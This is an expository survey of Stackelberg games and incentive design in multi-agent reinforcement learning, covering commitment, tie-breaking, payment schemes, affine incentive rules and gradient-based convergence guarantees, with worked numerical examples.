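# Incentive design as a Stackelberg game in multi-agent reinforcement learning: formulations, solvers and convergence guarantees

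## Leaders, followers and learning: the background

In a Stackelberg game, one party, the leader, commits to a course of action, and one or more others, the followers, observe the commitment and then do what is best for themselves. The game is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose 1934 book on markets described one firm fixing its output and a rival choosing its own after seeing the first firm's. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2021) uses taxation as its example. The government sets a tax rate, and a citizen then decides how much to work. The citizen cares about post-tax income per unit of labour, while the government cares about a weighted mix of revenue and the citizen's welfare.

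Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When a designer sets payments, taxes or rules for such agents, the followers are learning programs, and often the designer is one too. Game theorists and machine learning researchers both have methods for this problem. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches the vocabularies of the two fields, game theorists ask how much commitment is worth to the leader, while reinforcement learning researchers ask how to differentiate through the follower's solution.

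### Best response and commitment

Let x be the leader's strategy and y the follower's, and let L(x, y) and F(x, y) be their payoffs. A best response to x is any y that makes F(x, y) as large as possible. Call the set of them BR(x). The leader's problem is then

maximise L(x, y) over x, where y belongs to BR(x).

This is a bilevel problem, in which the leader's optimisation problem has the follower's as a constraint. A solution, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, consists of the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it.

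The more familiar Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. A Stackelberg leader instead expects the follower to change strategy when the leader changes its own, and most of the difficulty in computing a Stackelberg solution comes from this response.

A game in which each player has two actions is enough to show the effect of commitment. Jeong and Lee (2026) use the game below to test a learning method in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

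| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays 1** | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| **Leader plays 2** | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Suppose first that both players move at once. If the leader plays 1, the follower prefers 2 (0.9 against 0.3). If the follower plays 2, the leader prefers 2 (0.9 against 0.2). If the leader plays 2, the follower prefers 1 (0.8 against 0.1), and if the follower plays 1, the leader prefers 1 (0.8 against 0.5). For every pair of actions, one player would gain by switching, so there is no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, that is, without randomising. There is one in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. The leader plays action 1 with probability 7/13, the follower plays action 1 with probability 7/10, and the leader earns 0.62 on average.

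If the leader commits to action 1, the follower responds with action 2 and the leader receives 0.2. If the leader commits to action 2, the follower responds with action 1 and the leader receives 0.5. The leader's best pure commitment is therefore action 2.

The commitment is worth that only if the leader cannot take it back. Once the follower has chosen action 1, the leader would prefer to switch to action 1 and receive 0.8, and a follower who anticipated this would not have chosen 1. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) states that the commitment must be absolute and that the follower must see it before moving.

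The leader also does worse here than the 0.62 it gets when nobody commits, which can happen with pure commitments. Conitzer's example is rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" in advance hurts the leader but announcing an even mixture of all three does not.

### Committing to a mixture

Suppose the leader commits to playing action 1 with probability p, and the follower knows p but not which action will be drawn. The follower's expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.5p from its action 1 and 0.1 + 0.8p from its action 2. These are equal at p = 7/13, or about 0.54. The follower plays action 1 below that point and action 2 above it.

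The leader can now solve its problem separately for each follower action. While the follower plays 1, the leader earns 0.5 + 0.3p, which rises with p, so its best choice is the highest p at which the follower still plays 1. This is 7/13, which gives the leader about 0.66. While the follower plays 2, the leader earns 0.9 − 0.7p, which falls with p, so its best choice is the lowest p at which the follower plays 2. This is also 7/13, but it gives the leader only about 0.52. The leader therefore takes the first option, with a payoff of about 0.66.

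| Probability of leader's action 1 | Follower's answer | Leader gets | Follower gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 7/13 | 1 (tie) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 7/13 | 2 (tie) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 0.56 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The same procedure works for any finite two-player game. For each follower action, it finds the leader's best mixture among those to which that action is a best response, then it keeps the best of these mixtures. Each search is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so the optimal mixed commitment can be found in polynomial time, as Conitzer notes. Computing a Nash equilibrium of the same game is harder, as far as anyone knows.

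When a leader has two followers who respond by playing a Nash equilibrium between themselves, the solution is called a Stackelberg-Nash equilibrium. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* cites a 2017 result by Basilico and colleagues that, in general games of this kind, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the leader's best commitment to within a polynomial factor, unless P = NP. This matters for incentive design, which usually involves many followers, but it is a worst-case result, and particular games can be much easier.

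The result depends on what the follower sees as well as on what the leader chooses. If the leader tosses its weighted coin first and the follower sees the outcome, the follower responds to a pure action, and the leader's expected payoff is a weighted average of 0.2 and 0.5. Bai and colleagues accordingly consider only pure strategies for the leader, since in their setting the follower observes the action itself. A taxpayer also sees the posted tax rate, whereas an attacker may learn over time how often guards visit a gate without knowing where they are today. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies another form of commitment, in which the leader changes the game by promising payments that depend on the outcome.

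### Ties

At p = 7/13 the follower is indifferent, so the leader gets 0.66 or 0.52 depending on which action the follower picks. Optimistic tie-breaking assumes that an indifferent follower does what is best for the leader, and the resulting solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Pessimistic tie-breaking assumes the follower does what is worst for the leader, which gives a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Bai and colleagues use the pessimistic convention in their main results because it gives the leader a worst-case guarantee.

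The tie-breaking assumption usually matters little, because the leader can move slightly away from the tie. At p = 0.53 the follower strictly prefers action 1 and the leader still earns 0.659. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) showed that in almost all games the highest payoff a leader can reach under optimistic tie-breaking equals the highest it can approach under pessimistic tie-breaking. They also showed that the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. In the example, the leader earns 0.66 by leading and 0.62 in the Nash equilibrium. It uses the same 7/13 mixture in both cases, and only the follower's behaviour differs.

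But the equality concerns the value, and the strategy is more fragile. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They prove that in almost all finite two-player games the best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. The leader's mixtures divide into regions, one for each follower action, in which that action is a best response. Within a region the leader's payoff is linear, so it is highest at a corner. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on a border between regions, where the follower is indifferent. In the example, the regions are the two intervals that meet at 7/13.

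The loss at the border isn't usually tiny either. Bulinski and colleagues draw the leader's payoffs uniformly from −W to W and show that the probability that the best commitment is mixed and has a gap of at most Δ is bounded in proportion to Δ/W. Here the gap is 0.14, with payoffs from 0.2 to 0.9.

This matters more when the players are learning than when they are calculating. A leader that raises p in small steps will see its payoff rise as 0.5 + 0.3p until the follower abandons action 1 and the payoff drops sharply. A follower whose estimates are slightly off may switch before p reaches that point. Stopping at p = 0.50 lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.01 and makes action 1 better for the follower by a clear margin of 0.05, which looks like a good trade for a learning system.

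### Markov decision processes and Markov games

So far each player has moved once, but reinforcement learning deals with agents that act repeatedly. Its standard model for a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). In the common version, the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

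A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, given the state. Its value function V(s) is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. Its Q-function Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. An agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q in each state, without further planning.

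Value iteration finds the optimal value function by repeated substitution. Start from any guess V₀ and compute, for every state,

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ at most. The errors therefore die out, and, as *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains through Banach's fixed-point theorem, the procedure has exactly one resting point, which is the optimal value function. Q-value iteration is the same with Q in place of V. Q-learning is a relative that works from sampled experience when the agent does not know the transition probabilities.

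Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The policy depends on parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) is the expected return. The agent repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction of

∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ],

where the sum runs over time steps t. In words, the agent makes an action more likely in proportion to how well things tend to go after it. These methods cope with very large problems, but a small step uphill leads to the top of the nearest hill at best.

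A Markov game extends the MDP to several players. The next state depends on everyone's actions, and each player has its own reward. In the Stackelberg version that Jeong and Lee use, the leader picks an action a in state s, the follower sees it and picks b, and the state then changes. The follower's policy, π²(b | s, a), therefore depends on both the state and the leader's action. The two-by-two game, repeated forever, is a Markov game with one state.

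If the leader fixes its policy, a lone follower faces an ordinary MDP, and everything above applies to it. The leader's rewards, however, depend on what the follower has learned to do, which changes whenever the leader changes its policy. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, a standard fact restated in *Reinforcement Learning* (2020), but the leader in the two-by-two game gains 0.16 by randomising if the follower sees only the probabilities of the leader's actions. The argument for value iteration can also fail, because the leader's update depends on the follower's current best response, which may change abruptly. Jeong and Lee note that the updates can then cycle without converging.

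### What a convergence guarantee can promise

A convergence guarantee is a theorem about where a learning procedure ends up. These theorems guarantee quite different things, even when they all contain the word "converges".

The strongest guarantee for a leader is convergence from any starting point to a **global optimum**, the best of all available commitments. Value iteration provides this for one agent in an MDP, and linear programming finds the global optimum in the one-shot two-player game. Such guarantees are rare for learning in Stackelberg Markov games. Jeong and Lee describe the earlier theory as limited to local convergence and dependent on strong assumptions, such as a myopic follower that maximises only its immediate reward.

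A **local equilibrium** is a point where the follower is responding well and the leader cannot gain from a small change once the follower's reaction is taken into account, though a large change might still help. Theorems about such points are often local too, meaning that they apply only if learning starts close enough to the equilibrium. A designer cannot easily check this without knowing where the equilibrium is.

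At a **stationary point** the relevant first-order conditions hold. For a smooth unconstrained problem, this means that the gradient is zero. The point may be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point. Whether a point is stationary also depends on which learner's gradient is taken, and of which function. In the two-by-two game, two learners who each ignore the other's reactions both have a zero gradient at the mixed Nash equilibrium, where the leader earns 0.62. A leader who took the follower's reaction into account would find that a small move, to p = 0.50, earns 0.65.

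The last kind of guarantee is a **value within some error** of the best. If the error is small, this can be more useful than exact convergence to a stationary point, so the four kinds can't be strictly ranked. It matters whether the error is measured in payoffs or in distance between strategies, because a bound on distance gives little information about payoffs when the follower's response can jump. In the table above, the commitment p = 0.56 is closer to the optimal 7/13 than p = 0.50 is, but it earns 0.51 while p = 0.50 earns 0.65.

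Some guarantees leave an error that more samples or more rounds cannot remove. Bai and colleagues prove that a learner with noisy samples cannot, in general, get within an arbitrarily small ε of the best value, because no finite amount of data can distinguish a tie from a near-tie. They instead guarantee a value within ε plus a gap that depends on the game. Jeong and Lee bound the error in the leader's Q-function after k rounds by 6γᵏ/(1 − γ) + 3ε/(1 − γ). The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second remains. Here ε bounds how much one player's value can drop when the other departs from its chosen action, so the designer cannot reduce it at will as in Bai and colleagues' guarantee.

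## How a designer's goal becomes the leader's problem

A platform or an authority often wants people to behave in a certain way, such as booking early or driving outside rush hour, but cannot order them to. It can only change what they gain from each choice, usually at a cost. A bilevel problem can represent the designer's goal, people's responses and the cost of the incentives.

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, write it for side payments, which are rewards that the leader adds to what the followers already earn. There are n followers, each with its own MDP. Follower i has a reward rᵢ(s, a) and receives a further x(i, s, a) ≥ 0 from the leader when it takes action a in state s. Its value under policy πᵢ is

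Vᵢ(πᵢ; x) = E[ Σ γᵢᵗ ( rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) + x(i, sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

and the leader's problem is

maximise L(π₁, …, πₙ) − w · C(x) over x, where each πᵢ maximises Vᵢ(πᵢ; x).

Here L is the leader's discounted reward, C(x) is the cost of the payments, and w is the weight the leader gives that cost. The payments affect L only through the followers' behaviour. L can depend on what all the followers do together, so paying one follower may be worthwhile only if another also changes its behaviour.

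The payment table can be large, with 4,000 entries for ten followers, 100 states and four actions. But the leader doesn't have to pay at every step. The followers plan ahead, so a bonus in one state can draw them there from distant states. Wei and colleagues allow a follower to have several optimal policies and assume optimistic tie-breaking, meaning that the follower chooses the one that is best for the leader.

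### Payments in the two-by-two game

Without payments, the leader's best pure commitment in the two-by-two game is action 2, which gives it a payoff of 0.5. It would do better if both players chose action 2, which gives it 0.9, or action 1, which gives it 0.8.

Suppose the leader can also pay the follower. If the leader commits to action 2, the follower loses 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by choosing action 2 instead of action 1, so the leader must pay at least 0.7 to make the follower willing to choose it. If the leader commits to action 1, the corresponding minimum is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

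| Leader's action, follower's action | Payment needed | Follower ends with | Leader's objective at w = 1 | Leader's objective at w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.725 |

At w = 1 neither payment is worth making. At w = 0.25 the leader does best by inducing (2, 2), which yields 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.725. The leader switches from not paying to inducing (2, 2) when w falls below 4/7, or about 0.57. A leader that can also randomise already gets 0.66 without paying, so payments are worthwhile for it only when w is below about 0.34. A payment of exactly 0.7 leaves the follower indifferent, but at w = 0.25 the leader can break the tie by paying 0.71, which lowers its objective by only 0.0025.

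The choice of w affects which outcome the leader prefers. At w = 1, a payment costs the leader exactly what the follower gains, and the leader gets (2, 1) without paying. The two players' payoffs there add up to 1.3, the highest total of the four outcomes. At w = 0.25, the leader pays to move to (2, 2), where the total is 1.0, the lowest of the four. The follower still ends with 0.8, but the leader keeps only 0.2 when payments are counted in full. This may be fine for learning programs, where a payment can be just a number added to a reward signal, but a weight of 0.25 would be hard to defend if the payments were public money.

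### What the leader can change

A tax is a negative payment, though a tax schedule usually has fewer free parameters than a payment scheme. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) let the leader set the marginal tax rates for seven income brackets in a simulated economy that returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. They note that giving each agent the average payoff works badly because equal redistribution of income lowers productivity.

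A leader may instead change what happens after an action. Wei and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and others in which a designer adjusts a follower's transition probabilities, its rewards, or both. For example, a traffic authority that retimes its signals changes how long each route takes without paying anyone. Changing the transition probabilities can affect the leader's reward even if no follower changes its policy, because the same actions now lead to different states.

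In other problems, the leader is a player and influences the followers through its own actions. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If the leader commits to tit-for-tat, copying the follower's last move, the follower's best response is to cooperate.

### Committing to a rule

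In a reverse Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a rule that makes its action depend on the follower's. Tit-for-tat, a tax schedule and the payment table x(i, s, a) are all rules of this kind. *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) divides the leader's problem into two steps. The leader first finds the pair of decisions it would choose if it controlled both players, v* for itself and y* for the follower. It then looks for a rule g such that g(y*) = v* and y* maximises the follower's payoff F(g(y), y).

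An ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which g is constant. One can also treat the whole rule as one large action, as with the payment table in the bilevel problem above.

The idea comes from control engineering. *On the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games* (Simaan and Cruz, 1973) helped bring Stackelberg's solution into that field from economics. *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) describes what followed. Researchers long thought it difficult to solve games in which the leader reacts to what it observes, even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Then three groups, including Tamer Başar's, independently found solutions in which, to general surprise, the leader did as well as if the follower had shared its goal.

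Ho and colleagues used the term "reversed Stackelberg problem" for a game in which the leader announces its strategy first but acts second, after seeing what the follower has done. *A control-theoretic view on incentives* (Luh, Olsder and Ho, 1982) treated incentives as feedback. The leader observes an action and returns a payment, much as a thermostat measures a temperature and adjusts the heating.

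The crudest rule is a threat to punish the follower severely unless it does what the leader wants. Ho and colleagues object that carrying out this punishment may hurt the leader too, in which case the follower has little reason to believe the threat.

*Reverse Stackelberg games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) gives an example of a gentler rule. The leader chooses v to minimise (y − 5)² + v², and the follower chooses y to minimise v² + y² − vy. The leader's cost would be zero at v = 0 and y = 5, but it can't reach that point in an ordinary Stackelberg game because the follower responds to any v with y = v/2. Its best choice is v = 2, which leads to y = 1 and a cost of 20. If the leader instead announces the rule v = 2y − 10, the follower's cost becomes 3y² − 30y + 100, which is lowest at y = 5. The leader then plays v = 0, and its cost is zero.

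This rule raises the follower's cost from 3 to 25, and the follower complies only because the alternatives cost more. At y = 0, for example, the rule gives v = −10 and a cost of 100. Economic models of contracts usually include a participation constraint, which lets the follower refuse a bad offer. Groot and colleagues note that this constraint does not appear directly in the control-theoretic versions. A designer whose followers can leave has to add it.

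### When a straight-line payment is enough

The rule v = 2y − 10 is affine, meaning that its graph is a straight line. *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games* (Zheng and Basar, 1982) showed that affine rules are enough for a wide class of problems. If the follower's cost is strictly convex, the pairs (v, y) that cost the follower no more than the leader's target form a set with a curved edge. The target lies on that edge, and a straight line can touch the set there and nowhere else. If the leader announces this line as its rule, the follower chooses the target, because every other point on the line costs it more. In the example above, the touching line has slope 2.

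The argument holds only if the leader's decision affects the follower's cost near the target, since otherwise the leader would have no influence there. It also assumes that the leader sees the follower's action. Zheng and Basar show that an affine rule can still be optimal when the leader sees only part of that action, but the best outcome the leader can achieve is then generally worse.

When the leader's decision is an amount of money added to the follower's cost, it always has an influence. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, prove a lemma for this case with n followers who affect one another. Follower i chooses a number yᵢ from an interval and bears the cost ℓᵢ(y) + gᵢ(y), where ℓᵢ is its own cost and gᵢ is the leader's charge, or a payment to the follower if negative. The leader wants the actions y*, inside the intervals, and the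 charges u*. The lemma states that it can get both with the affine rule

gᵢ(y) = pᵢyᵢ + (uᵢ* − pᵢyᵢ*), where pᵢ = −∂ℓᵢ/∂yᵢ at y*.

The costs must be twice continuously differentiable and satisfy a condition called diagonal strict convexity. Let G(y) be the list of marginal costs ∂ℓᵢ/∂yᵢ, one for each follower, and let ∇G(y) be the matrix of their derivatives. The condition holds if there is a diagonal matrix R with positive diagonal entries such that R∇G(y) plus its transpose is positive definite at every y. Roughly, each follower's marginal cost must rise with its own action by enough to outweigh the effects of the other followers' actions.

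An affine charge adds the constant pᵢ to follower i's marginal cost, so ∇G stays the same. The convexity condition therefore still holds and guarantees exactly one Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is y*, because the charge cancels each follower's marginal cost there, so no follower gains by moving.

By the same lemma, the affine charge is never higher than any other convex charge that depends only on a follower's own action and leads to the same target, because a convex curve never falls below its tangent. The charges are all equal at the target, so the leader collects the same amount there whichever it uses.

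For example, suppose two firms pump water from the same well, and firm i's cost is yᵢ² − 3yᵢ + ½y₁y₂, where yᵢ is the amount it pumps and the last term is the harm the other firm's pumping does to it. Without incentives, each firm pumps 1.2 units, and their costs add up to −2.88 (a negative cost is a profit). The total is lowest, at −3, when each pumps 1 unit. The formula gives pᵢ = −(2 − 3 + ½) = ½. To collect nothing overall, the leader charges each firm ½ per unit and refunds each a flat ½. The charge per unit equals the harm that one more unit does to the other firm, as in the standard economic remedy for pollution.

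The formula can fail without the convexity condition. Suppose a follower's cost is −y² for y between −1 and 1, and the leader's target is 0. The marginal cost there is zero, so the formula gives a charge that doesn't depend on y, yet 0 is the follower's worst choice. Finite games are a borderline case because a follower's payoff is linear in the probability with which it plays an action. In the two-by-two game, a payment of slightly more than 0.7 for action 2 makes the follower always play that action. Payments can keep it playing a mixture only if they make it exactly indifferent between the two actions.

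The leader also has to know the followers' marginal costs at the target, or learn them from their responses.

### Reaching the social optimum and paying for it

In the lemma, the leader achieves its target exactly. Vasileiou and colleagues attribute this to payments being added to costs, which lets the leader reshape each follower's cost as needed. In an ordinary Stackelberg game, the leader chooses only its own action, so it can only reach points on the follower's response curve, which is y = v/2 in the example from Groot and colleagues. If the leader's target is the social optimum, the outcome that is best for everyone together, an affine payment can reach it even when no ordinary commitment can.

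Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, point out that the control literature of the 1980s took the leader's target as given and generally ignored what incentive payments cost the leader. In their own model the leader bears that cost, and they expect the result to fall short of the social optimum.

A small example shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each unit of a follower's effort is worth 4 to the leader, and e units cost the follower e². The joint gain is highest, at 4, when e = 2. If the leader offers only a price per unit, its best price is 2, the follower supplies one unit, and the joint gain is 3. A higher price would bring more effort, but the leader would have to pay it on every unit. If the leader can also charge a flat fee, it can pay 4 per unit, charge 4 for taking part, and keep the whole joint gain of 4. The affine rule's constant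 term allows for such a fee. In the case that Matt and colleagues solve, the leader pays a state-dependent price per unit and charges no flat fee.

In *Optimal Incentive Strategy in a Discounted Stochastic Stackelberg Game*, Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky reach the optimum without a fee. Their leader is a manager who pays several producers, and a producer who makes nothing has no costs. The manager first solves a single MDP as though she ran production herself and bore all the costs, which gives a target action for each producer in each state. She then reimburses every producer's costs, whatever action it takes, and adds a tiny bonus that is largest at the target action. The reimbursement leaves the producers indifferent between actions, so the bonus is enough to make the target the only Nash equilibrium.

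The manager comes within any chosen ε of the best possible value, even under pessimistic tie-breaking. She can never keep more than revenue minus costs, because a producer can always secure at least zero by making nothing. The scheme requires her to know every producer's costs, and it is cheap only because the producers earn nothing without her. In the two-by-two game, by contrast, the follower can already get 0.8 or 0.9, and the leader must match that.

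### Independent followers, interacting followers and crowds

The constraint in the bilevel problem depends on how the followers affect one another. In the model of Wei and colleagues, the followers are **independent**, meaning that one follower's action does not change another's states or rewards. Each follower therefore solves its own MDP, and only the leader has to consider them together.

The leader's problem is harder when the followers play a game with one another, because the leader's choice determines that game, which may have several Nash equilibria. Gerstgrasser and Parkes use the example of the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. If both diners are followers, the leader's payoff may depend on where they meet, so the problem isn't fully specified until it includes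 which equilibrium they will play.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes use an oracle to specify which equilibrium the followers play. The oracle takes the leader's policy and returns an equilibrium or a probability distribution over equilibria. Rokhlin and Ougolnitsky assume the followers play the equilibrium that is worst for the leader. Under the convexity condition of Vasileiou and colleagues, there is only one equilibrium, so no selection rule is needed.

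With very many followers, it can be easier to model them as a continuum, which is called a mean-field model. No single follower can affect the distribution of states and actions in the population, so each treats it as fixed. The constraint then requires both that the policy is optimal given the payments and the distribution, and that a population following the policy produces that same distribution.

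Road tolls are a simple case. Suppose one road always takes an hour, and another takes q hours when a fraction q of drivers use it. Without a toll, everyone takes the second road and spends an hour on it. A toll on that road worth half an hour splits the drivers evenly, and the average travel time falls to 45 minutes. The leader sets only one toll, however many drivers there are, but the leader still has to find the split at which no driver wants to switch.

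### The difference from opponent shaping

In all these formulations, the leader judges its choice by what happens after the followers have fully responded. In opponent shaping, a related line of research, an agent also accounts for how others learn, but they learn only a little between its updates. According to Gerstgrasser and Parkes, opponent shaping aims to predict and exploit how others learn, while Stackelberg methods look for strategies that hold up however much the others adapt.

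In the two-by-two game without payments, suppose the follower always plays the best response to the leader's previous action. A leader that alternates between its two actions then receives 0.8 and 0.9 in turn. Its average of 0.85 is well above the 0.66 from the best mixed commitment, while the follower averages only 0.2. If the follower works out the pattern and responds to the leader's current action instead, the leader receives 0.2 and 0.5 in turn. Its average falls to 0.35, which is less than it would get by always playing action 2.

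Yang and colleagues pose a bilevel problem in which the followers reach their optimum, but find that waiting for this before each change of incentives would take far too many samples. Their leader therefore updates after a limited number of the followers' learning steps and differentiates through those steps. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that a method is not guaranteed to reach a Stackelberg equilibrium if it does not train the followers to convergence.

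## Proofs of local convergence for gradient learning

A gradient method adjusts an incentive in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the leader's cost fastest. That direction depends on whether the leader treats the followers' behaviour as fixed or expects them to respond. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, derived the gradient that accounts for the followers' response and studied which points a leader using it can converge to.

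### The leader's total derivative

Fiez and colleagues have the players minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs. The leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, both lists of real numbers, and their costs are f₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y) respectively. D₁ and D₂ denote derivatives with respect to x and y.

If r(x) is the follower's best response and y is unconstrained, the slope of the follower's cost is zero there:

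D₂f₂(x, r(x)) = 0.

This stays true as x varies, so the derivative of the left side with respect to x is also zero:

D₂₁f₂ + D₂²f₂ · Dr = 0, which gives Dr = −(D₂²f₂)⁻¹ D₂₁f₂.

The implicit function theorem guarantees that a smooth response r exists near such a point if the matrix D₂²f₂ is invertible. The chain rule then gives the leader's total derivative, also called the hypergradient:

Df₁ = D₁f₁ + D₂f₁ · Dr = D₁f₁ − D₂f₁ (D₂²f₂)⁻¹ D₂₁f₂.

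D₁f₁ is the direct effect of the incentive on the leader's cost, such as the money the leader pays out. D₂f₁ measures how much the leader's cost changes when the follower acts differently. D₂₁f₂ measures how far the incentive shifts the follower's marginal cost. D₂²f₂, the follower's Hessian, is the curvature of its cost. The formula divides by this curvature because a follower with a sharply curved cost needs only a small move to bring its marginal cost back to zero.

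If the curvature is zero in some direction, the formula divides by zero. The follower may then have many best responses, or its best response may jump. In the two-by-two game, the follower's payoff is linear in its own strategy, and its best response jumps at p = 7/13. A leader can use the total derivative in such a game only after smoothing the follower's response, for example with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for random behaviour.

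The Hessian can also be very large, with a trillion entries for a follower with a million parameters. Fiez and colleagues never compute the whole matrix, because the formula uses only the product of its inverse and a vector. In their experiments, five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for linear equations, were accurate enough. Other methods do not use the Hessian at all.

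### A quadratic incentive problem

Suppose a follower chooses its effort y to minimise (y − x)²/2, where x is the incentive set by the leader. The follower's best response is y = x. The leader minimises (y − 1)²/2 + cx²/2, with c = 0.5, which penalises large incentives and any effort other than 1.

The leader's direct gradient is D₁f₁ = 0.5x. It includes the cost of the incentive but not the benefit, because x affects the leader's goal only through y. A leader who follows this gradient lowers x to 0. The follower then makes no effort, and the leader's cost is 1/2.

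For the total derivative, D₂f₁ = y − 1, D₂₁f₂ = −1 and D₂²f₂ = 1, so Dr = 1 and

Df₁ = 0.5x + (y − 1).

With y = x, this is zero at x = 2/3, where the leader's cost is (1/3)²/2 + 0.25 × (2/3)² = 1/6.

When the follower's Hessian is close to singular, its inverse is huge and the leader's steps become erratic. Fiez and colleagues therefore add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, as do Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, who use (D₂²f₂ + λI)⁻¹. They show that the leader's update approaches the total derivative as λ goes to 0 and the direct gradient as λ goes to infinity. In the quadratic problem this makes the incentive too small:

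| λ | Incentive x | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total derivative) | 0.67 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 0.354 |
| ∞ (direct gradient) | 0 | 0.500 |

Light regularisation does the leader little harm here, but a designer who raises λ until training looks stable may remove most of the reason to offer an incentive.

Some methods drop the indirect term. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only the direct gradient and has the leader learn more slowly than the follower, with a guarantee of reaching a first-order stationary point. In the quadratic problem, slowing the leader would not help, because the direct gradient is 0.5x whatever the follower does. Dropping the term is harmless in a zero-sum game, where f₂ = −f₁, because D₂f₂ is zero once the follower has responded, so D₂f₁ and the indirect term are also zero.

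### Differential Stackelberg equilibrium

A zero total derivative shows only that the leader is at a stationary point. Fiez and colleagues add conditions on curvature to rule out maxima and saddle points. In the fuller definition of their published version, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, a pair (x*, y*) is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if

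- Df₁ = 0 and D₂f₂ = 0, and
- D²f₁ and D₂²f₂ are both positive definite.

Here D²f₁ is the second derivative of f₁(x, r(x)), the leader's cost after the follower has responded. Positive definite means the cost curves upwards in every direction. In the quadratic problem, D²f₁ = 1.5 and D₂²f₂ = 1, so x = y = 2/3 qualifies.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a local Stackelberg equilibrium. In the zero-sum game with f(x, y) = xy, the point (0, 0) is an equilibrium but fails the conditions because the follower's curvature there is zero. Fiez and colleagues prove that in almost all zero-sum games, every local Stackelberg equilibrium meets the conditions.

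A differential Stackelberg equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the leader. Suppose the follower's cost is changed to (y − x²)²/2, so that it responds with y = x², and the leader minimises (y − 1)²/2 + 0.05(x − 1)². The leader's best choice is x = 1, at a cost of 0, but another equilibrium at x ≈ −0.95 has a cost of about 0.19. If the leader starts to the left of x ≈ −0.05 and takes small gradient steps, while the follower stays close to its best response, the leader will converge to the worse equilibrium.

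### Learning at two speeds

The total derivative is exact only when the follower is already at its best response. If the follower is also learning by gradient steps, it will usually be somewhat behind. Fiez and colleagues handle this by having the leader learn more slowly. In round k the updates are

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − γ₁,ₖ (Df₁(xₖ, yₖ) + noise),

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − γ₂,ₖ (D₂f₂(xₖ, yₖ) + noise),

where the noise averages zero and the ratio γ₁,ₖ/γ₂,ₖ goes to zero. With step sizes of 1/k for the leader and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower, the leader's step is a tenth of the follower's after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after a million. Each player's step sizes must add up to infinity, so that it can travel any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise eventually dies out.

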